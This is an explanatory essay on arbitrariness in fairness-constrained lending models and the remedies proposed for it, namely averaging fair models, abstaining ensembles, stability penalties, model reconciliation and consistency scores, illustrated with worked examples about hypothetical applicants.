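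The design may also have hidden an effect, because participants read that multiplicity was common before they gave their first ratings, and some may have rated the system lower from the start. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of learning that this particular system had a competing model.

Participants had much clearer views about what to do when two models disagree. Each made eight choices between pairs of methods, some of which came with a small extra cost.

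- They chose to let a human expert decide in 79.5% of the pairs that offered this option, more often than any other method.
- They chose a random outcome in only 27.9% of the pairs that offered it. Only automatically giving the person the bad outcome was about as unpopular.
- They generally disliked using the original model and ignoring the disagreement, but usually preferred even this to a random outcome.

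The last preference is puzzling because, as Meyer and colleagues point out, someone who faces the decision once and doesn't know the original model's output is in the same position either way. They suggest that people may value the predictability of a fixed model or be thinking of repeated decisions.

Participants were more willing to accept chance for rewards than for punishments. When they could suggest their own solutions, many proposed a random choice for airline upgrades, which are limited in number, much like the scarce goods for which Jain and colleagues recommend lotteries. For job probation, tumor detection and access to a preventive care plan, over 80% suggested involving a human.

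None of the questions were about a decision changed to meet a group fairness target, and participants never learned that a prediction about themselves depended on the choice of model. Meyer and colleagues expect that people in that position, like Marc, would rate the system as less fair.

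## Reducing arbitrary decisions while keeping group fairness

A bank can keep a fairness constraint and still make Dana's outcome depend less on the random seed. Long and colleagues propose training many fair models and averaging their scores, so that chance differences between models tend to cancel out. Other researchers leave unstable cases undecided, make training itself more stable, or correct models until their predictions agree. Few of them measured whether their methods preserved group fairness.

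### Averaging the scores of fair models

Suppose two branches of the bank each train m fair models with independent seeds and average each applicant's scores. Long and colleagues prove that, for any one applicant, the probability that the two averages differ by ν or more is at most

4 · exp(−ν²m / 2).

The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which applies because changing one model can move an average of m scores by at most 1/m. Both averages have the same expected value, so they can be ν apart only if at least one of them is ν/2 or more away from it. The inequality limits each average's probability of being that far away to 2 · exp(−ν²m / 2), and adding the two limits gives the bound.

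With 30 models per branch, the bound is 0.09 for a difference of 0.5 and 3.4 for a difference of 0.1. The second bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 880 models per branch, and a guarantee covering 1,000 applicants at once would take about 2,260.

The bound is loose because it has to hold for any pattern of scores between 0 and 1. Averaging m models divides the spread of a single model's score by √m. Even for an applicant who gets 0 from half the models and 1 from the other half, 30 models reduce the spread from 0.5 to 0.09. For the same applicant, about 190 models would keep the two branches' averages within 0.1 of each other 95% of the time. Dana's spread of 0.12 would fall to 0.02 with 30 models.

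Long and colleagues tested averaging on random forests corrected for group fairness with exponentiated gradient. For each number of models averaged, they built ten averages and measured how much each student's score varied across them. For the least stable students, averaging 30 models on ENEM and 17 on HSLS reduced the spread to the level of the forests before correction.

That comparison favors averaging because it measures averages of many fair models against single original models. Averaging 30 original forests would reduce their spread too. A bank can therefore use the result to find how many fair models it must average to undo the increase in spread, but not to judge whether averages of fair models are as stable as averages of original models.

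The main drawback is the amount of training. Exponentiated gradient already fits several classifiers to produce one fair model, and the bank would have to repeat this 17 to 30 times. Long and colleagues acknowledge that retraining limits their approach for large models. The bank could also weight the models by how much they improve accuracy, but the guarantee holds only if no model gets too much weight. If one model has half the weight, its seed can move the average by up to 0.5, however many other models the bank adds.

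### From stable scores to stable decisions

Two averages can be almost equal and still fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If Dana's expected score is 0.55, her average score across 30 models would be above the threshold about 99% of the time. If her expected score were 0.501 with the same spread, the bank would need to average about 58,000 models for her to be above it 98% of the time.

To extend their result to decisions, Long and colleagues add the condition that few people have an average score near 0.5. More precisely, each average must have a probability below θ of giving a random person a score within δ of 0.5. If two averages are both outside this band and lead to opposite decisions, they are at least 2δ apart, so the first result applies with ν = 2δ. The probability that the two branches disagree about a random person is then at most

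4 · exp(−2δ²m) + 2θ.

With 30 models, a band extending 0.25 on each side of 0.5, and a share θ = 2% of people inside it, the bound is 0.13. Adding models shrinks the first term but does not help people whose expected score is close to 0.5. The bound for a guarantee covering 1,000 people at once is 1,000 times as large, so it is useless unless θ is below 1 in 2,000.

The theorem requires average scores across models to be close to 0 or 1, but Long and colleagues support this condition by noting that individual fair models' scores tend to be. An applicant who gets 1 from half the models and 0 from the rest has an average near 0.5, even though every model gives her an extreme score. The condition is therefore most likely to fail for the people whose outcomes most depended on the seed. The reported fall in score spread also doesn't show how many of these people still get conflicting decisions.

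### Why an average of fair models can be unfair

Suppose three models each accept three of ten people in group A and three of ten in group B, so each satisfies statistical parity. All three accept the same people from A, but each accepts a different three from B, with no overlap. Averaging their decisions gives the three accepted people in A a score of 1 and nobody in B a score above 1/3. With a threshold of 0.5, the averaged model accepts 30% of A and nobody from B.

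Parity breaks when the bank applies the threshold, which turns a one-in-three chance of acceptance into certain rejection. If the bank instead used the average as each person's chance of acceptance, both groups would keep an expected rate of 30%. In this example, the group with less stable predictions loses out, but if each model accepted seven people from B and rejected a different three each time, the threshold would accept everyone in B.

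Long and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee the averaged model will be fair, but in their tests averaging kept most of the fairness improvement. On ENEM, the averaged models had a mean equalized odds gap of 0.06, compared with 0.04 for the individual fair models and 0.28 for the original models. On HSLS, the averaged models had a gap of 0.04.

A bank could avoid the problem by averaging the original models' scores first and then setting a threshold for each group, so that the constraint applies directly to the rule the bank will use. It would also run the fairness intervention once instead of 30 times. Applicants near the new thresholds could still get different decisions from another set of models.

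### Leaving unstable cases undecided

A majority vote can't settle the case of someone about whom the models are evenly split. Cooper and colleagues therefore let their ensemble abstain, in these steps:

1. Draw B new training sets by resampling the original records, and train a model on each.
2. Collect the B predictions for the applicant and calculate her self-consistency.
3. If it is at least κ, return the majority's prediction. Otherwise, abstain.

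With 101 models and κ at 0.75, the ensemble decides a case only if at least 87 models agree. An ensemble that split in about the same proportion as Dana's ten models would leave her case undecided.

This version is called simple ensembling. In "super" ensembling, each of the 101 models is itself a majority vote of models trained on resampled data. The first round of voting makes the predictions more stable, so the ensemble abstains less often, but the ensemble also makes more mistakes. Super ensembling also requires much more training. If each inner vote used 101 models too, the bank would have to train 10,201 models.

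On the Adult data, single random forests misclassified 17% of people. Among people who got a decision, the error rate was 8% with simple ensembling and 14% with super ensembling. The error rate was close to 40% for those whom simple ensembling left undecided. These figures imply that simple ensembling left roughly a quarter of people undecided. On COMPAS, it would leave almost half of defendants undecided if the models were random forests.

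The effect on group gaps was mixed. The table gives error rates among people who received a decision.

| Data and type of error | Group | Single models | Simple | Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, false negatives | women | 5.3% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| | men | 11.6% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| New York mortgages, false negatives | Hispanic or Latino | 10.1% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| | not Hispanic or Latino | 9.4% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
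| COMPAS, false positives | non-white | 14.7% | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| | white | 12.6% | 8.4% | 11.1% |

Simple ensembling reduced errors for every group in the table. But it narrowed the gap between groups only on Adult, and on the mortgage data it left Hispanic or Latino applicants with an error rate one and a half times that of the other group. As with the Texas mortgage figures, these rates appear to be shares of each whole group. On Adult, converting them to standard rates could reverse which sex fares worse, because far fewer women than men have high incomes.

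None of these ensembles enforced a group fairness constraint, so Cooper and colleagues didn't test whether abstention preserves one. Abstention can also hide a gap in acceptance rates between groups by removing people from the calculation. Suppose an ensemble decides 90 of 100 cases in group A and 70 of 100 in group B, and accepts half of the decided cases in each group. Both acceptance rates are 50% when only decided cases count. If the bank treats undecided applicants as rejected, the rates become 45% for group A and 35% for group B.

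Ensembling sometimes leaves more of one group than another without a decision. On Adult, simple ensembling left more men than women without one, while super ensembling made the rates more equal. On the New York mortgage data, the rates for the two ethnic groups were roughly equal. Cooper and colleagues say that large differences were uncommon, and that leaving more of one group without a decision is arguably better than making less accurate and more arbitrary predictions about that group.

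Undecided cases go to a process that doesn't use machine learning, such as review by a loan officer. Cooper and colleagues didn't test how well such a process works. If two loan officers would reach different conclusions about Dana, her outcome depends on who is on duty instead of on a random seed. A bank that relies on abstention would need to measure its reviewers' consistency and group rates too.

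### Abstaining by statistical test

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) uses a different rule for abstaining. The ensemble counts the votes for each class and calculates the probability of a lead as large as the one observed if models were equally likely to vote either way. It gives an answer only if that probability is at most α, usually 0.05.

With five models, even a unanimous vote has a probability of 0.0625, so the ensemble always abstains. For the ensemble to make a decision, at least nine of ten models must agree, or at least 15 of 20. With ten models, the ensemble would accept Omar and abstain on Dana.

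| | German Credit | Adult | Taiwanese Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with conflicting predictions from 24 single models | 57% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Undecided, ensemble of 10 | 29.1% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Undecided, ensemble of 20 | 16.5% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Accuracy of an ordinary vote of 20 | 74.7% | 84.2% | 82.2% |
| Accuracy of the ensemble of 20, undecided counted as errors | 66.4% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

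Black and colleagues compared 24 selective ensembles on each of these datasets and found nobody who got opposite answers from any two of them. The mathematical guarantee is weaker. If an ensemble abstains on a share β of people, two such ensembles differ on at most 2(α + β) of people on average, which is 19% for ensembles of ten on Adult. This bound also includes people for whom only one of the two ensembles abstains, while the finding covers only opposite answers.

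The two rules for abstaining treat close cases differently as the number of models grows. If 51% of all possible models would accept an applicant, that majority would usually be statistically significant in an ensemble of about 10,000, and the ensemble would accept her. Under the rule from Cooper and colleagues, her case would stay undecided however many models the bank trained, because with κ at 0.75 about 85% of models have to agree. A bank that mainly wants the same answer every time could use the statistical test, but a bank that wants a large majority of models to support each decision needs the stricter rule.

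Black and colleagues don't report group fairness. A selective ensemble of fair models could lose parity in the same way as an average of them, so the bank would have to check the gap between groups among the people who get a decision from the ensemble, and again after it has handled the cases the ensemble left undecided.

### Building stability into training

*Stable and Fair Classification* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2019) changes the training objective so that the bank needs only one model. The work was prompted by tests by Friedler and colleagues. In those tests, one method's ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across ten random splits of the Adult data.

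Their objective is to minimize

average loss + λ · ‖f‖², subject to the fairness constraint.

For a linear model, ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Large weights let a few records strongly influence people's scores, so penalizing large weights makes the model less sensitive to the sample. If the loss and the constraint are both convex, the penalty also leaves exactly one best model. Training to completion should then produce the same model from any seed, without any averaging.

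For logistic regression with suitably scaled features, the guarantee is that replacing one of N training records changes the loss on any applicant by at most 1/(λN). In the experiments, N was about 27,000, so with λ at 0.02 the limit is 0.002. But if two samples have no records in common, adding up the changes for all 27,000 replacements gives a limit of 50, which is too large to be useful.

Huang and Vishnoi measured how often models trained on different random samples disagreed. One method they tested, by Zafar and others, aims for equal acceptance rates between the sexes. Adding a penalty of 0.02 to this method cut the average number of conflicting predictions from 70 to 25, out of about 9,000 people. These numbers may be low because any two training samples shared about three-quarters of their records.

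Group fairness sometimes improved and sometimes got much worse. The table shows the lower group acceptance rate divided by the higher one, so 1 means the rates are equal.

| Method and attribute | Ratio without penalty | Ratio with λ = 0.05 | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar and others, race | 0.58 | 0.76 | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| Zafar and others, sex | 0.33 | 0.47 | 84.4% | 83.6% |
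| Kamishima and others, race | 0.57 | 0.30 | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| Kamishima and others, sex | 0.27 | 0.13 | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| Goel and others, race | 0.56 | 0.75 | 84.9% | 83.5% |
| Goel and others, sex | 0.28 | 0.23 | 85.0% | 83.9% |

None of these models is close to parity, even with the penalty. One reason is that the acceptance ratio is hard to optimize directly, so the methods constrain or penalize a convex substitute for it. A bank could satisfy the substitute exactly and still accept women at less than half the rate of men.

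This is the least demanding of the remedies, since it needs one training run and lowers accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. But the bank has to try several values of λ, because neither stability nor fairness improves steadily as λ rises. It also works only for models with a convex training problem, which excludes neural networks and random forests.

### Correcting models until they agree

Disagreement between two models can also be evidence about which of them is wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that two parties who agree on the data can't keep using models that differ substantially, because the data will show that at least one model needs correcting.

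Suppose model 1 gives a set of 200 applicants an average repayment probability of 0.70, and model 2 gives them 0.50. If 52% of such applicants repay, model 1's scores for them are too high by 0.18 on average. Lowering each score by 0.18 reduces the model's average squared error on these applicants by about 0.03. The parties then look for another set on which the models disagree. Each correction reduces a model's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. Roth and colleagues prove that it ends efficiently and produces models that nearly agree about almost everyone.

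Models that nearly agree on probabilities can still make conflicting decisions about people close to the threshold. And if there is no basis in the data for distinguishing Dana from the other 199 applicants in such a set, the correction moves all their scores by the same amount.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure for 25 accurate models. The procedure repeatedly picks the pairs of models that disagree most and finds the records on which one model in a pair gives clearly higher scores than the other. It then corrects the model with the larger squared error on those records, moving its scores partly toward the true outcomes and partly toward the average of all 25 models. With equal weights and an overall average of 0.60, model 1's scores would move down by 0.14 instead of 0.18. The procedure keeps a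 correction only if it reduces the error on records that the models didn't train on.

Two models count as disagreeing about a person if their scores differ by more than 0.05. The table shows changes relative to simply averaging the 25 models.

| | Adult | COMPAS | Moving home | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in disagreement | −99.7% | −99.8% | −90.5% | −96.1% |
| Change in accuracy | +0.3% | −0.7% | +1.0% | +2.6% |

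The falls in disagreement are limited evidence that the corrections are useful, because they are measured only among the 25 corrected models. A bank could remove all of that disagreement by replacing the 25 models with their average. For Dana, the important comparison is with another 25 models, trained with other seeds and corrected on other records, which might give her a different score. The gains in accuracy on three of the four datasets are better evidence.

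Haghighat and colleagues also propose two other steps. One adjusts a person's score if the model's scores for similar people are mostly too high or mostly too low. Used alone, this step reduced accuracy on all four datasets, by up to 4.2% on travel time. The other changes a person's recorded outcome if nearly all the models predict it incorrectly. In lending, this could relabel a person who repaid a loan as a defaulter because the models predicted a default, which would erase evidence of a mistake the models share.

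They don't measure group fairness, and reconciliation could undo it. Many fairness interventions deliberately move scores away from the best estimate of the outcome. If the bank lowered men's scores by 0.1 to equalize acceptance rates, reconciliation would tend to raise them again because it compares scores with actual repayments. The bank should therefore reconcile its original models first, then set group thresholds for the reconciled scores. Training and comparing 25 models takes about as much computation as averaging them, and the bank can train a single simpler model to imitate the reconciled scores.

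### What a bank could measure and disclose

Whatever remedy it chooses, a bank that has trained several models can tell each applicant what share of them would have accepted her. Training more models makes this estimate more precise. If six of ten models accept Dana, the true share could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. If 60 of 100 do, the range is about 50% to 70%.

The bank could record the same share for its original models, using the same seeds, to see whether the fairness intervention made her outcome less stable. If the bank uses an average or a selective ensemble, it should train several ensembles and report how often their decisions differ, because agreement among the models inside one ensemble doesn't measure how often separate ensembles disagree. The bank could publish the figures by group, along with the share of people left undecided.

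Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose a score for deciding which predictions a person should review. For M models fₖ with average score f̄(x), and S slightly altered versions vⱼ of the applicant's features, it is

c = | f̄(x) − ½ | − average over k and j of | fₖ(x) − fₖ(vⱼ) |.

The first term is how far the average score is from the threshold. The second is how much the models' scores change when the features change slightly. If the result is below a chosen cutoff, the case goes to a reviewer. In the table, the second term is 0.03 for everyone and the cutoff is 0.05.

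| Applicant | Average score | Accept / reject | Self-consistency rule (κ = 0.75) | Consistency score | Score rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.55 | 6 / 4 | undecided | 0.02 | review |
| Omar | 0.508 | 9 / 1 | accept | −0.02 | review |
| Ruth | 0.75 | 10 / 0 | accept | 0.22 | accept |

The rules give different results for Omar because nine of his ten models accept him, but only by small margins. A vote count gives those nine acceptances full weight, whereas the consistency score also depends on how close they are to the threshold.

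Banerjee and colleagues evaluate the rule by the wrong predictions it leaves unreviewed, which they call audit risk, and the correct predictions it sends for review, which they call audit cost. In tests with fine-tuned language models, using an ensemble instead of a single model substantially reduced audit risk and moderately increased the number of reviews. Fairly small ensembles gave results close to those of a much larger set of models. These results assume that the reviewer is always right.

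They also prove that an applicant with a high score under the full set of good models will probably get a high score from a small ensemble too. But the guarantee covers only people to whom all the good models give similar scores, so it doesn't cover someone like Dana, whose scores vary widely between models. The measure also doesn't compare groups, so a bank under a fairness constraint would have to check separately whether it sends one group to review more often.

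### Repeatable but not justified

Averaging models addresses Dana's complaint that another seed would have given her the loan, but it doesn't necessarily give her a good reason for the rejection. Cooper and colleagues point out that a training process can be perfectly self-consistent and always wrong, and Banerjee and colleagues make the same point about models that agree. In the hiring example, averaging a thousand models that all favor long hair would make that preference more consistent without justifying it.

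An average is still easier to defend than a single random model. It draws on all the bank's training runs and is often more accurate. Averaging also makes it harder for an employee to pick a seed that favors particular people. If Dana's average score is 0.48, the bank can tell her that this is its best estimate and that the threshold is 0.50. With a single model, the bank would have to admit that retraining might give her a score of 0.56.

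How much averaging helps depends on which choices the bank averages over. Averaging across seeds keeps the type of model, the fairness intervention and the fairness measure fixed. If Dana belongs to the better-off group, exponentiated gradient might reject her in nearly every run while group thresholds accept her in nearly every run. Each average would be stable, but her outcome would still depend on which intervention the developer picked. The bank could also average over interventions, but it would first have to justify which ones it includes.

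A stable rule also removes the chance of acceptance that some applicants had under unstable ones. If 49% of models would accept an applicant, an average of many models will usually reject her. If many lenders use the same average, she faces the systematic exclusion that Creel and Hellman consider wrong.

Abstention deals with the objection more directly, because the bank doesn't present a near-even split as a finding about the applicant. A loan officer can ask Dana for facts missing from the records, such as a new job or the reason for an old default, which can justify a decision. If the officer sees only the same records and has to meet the same group target, the decision may change without being any better justified.
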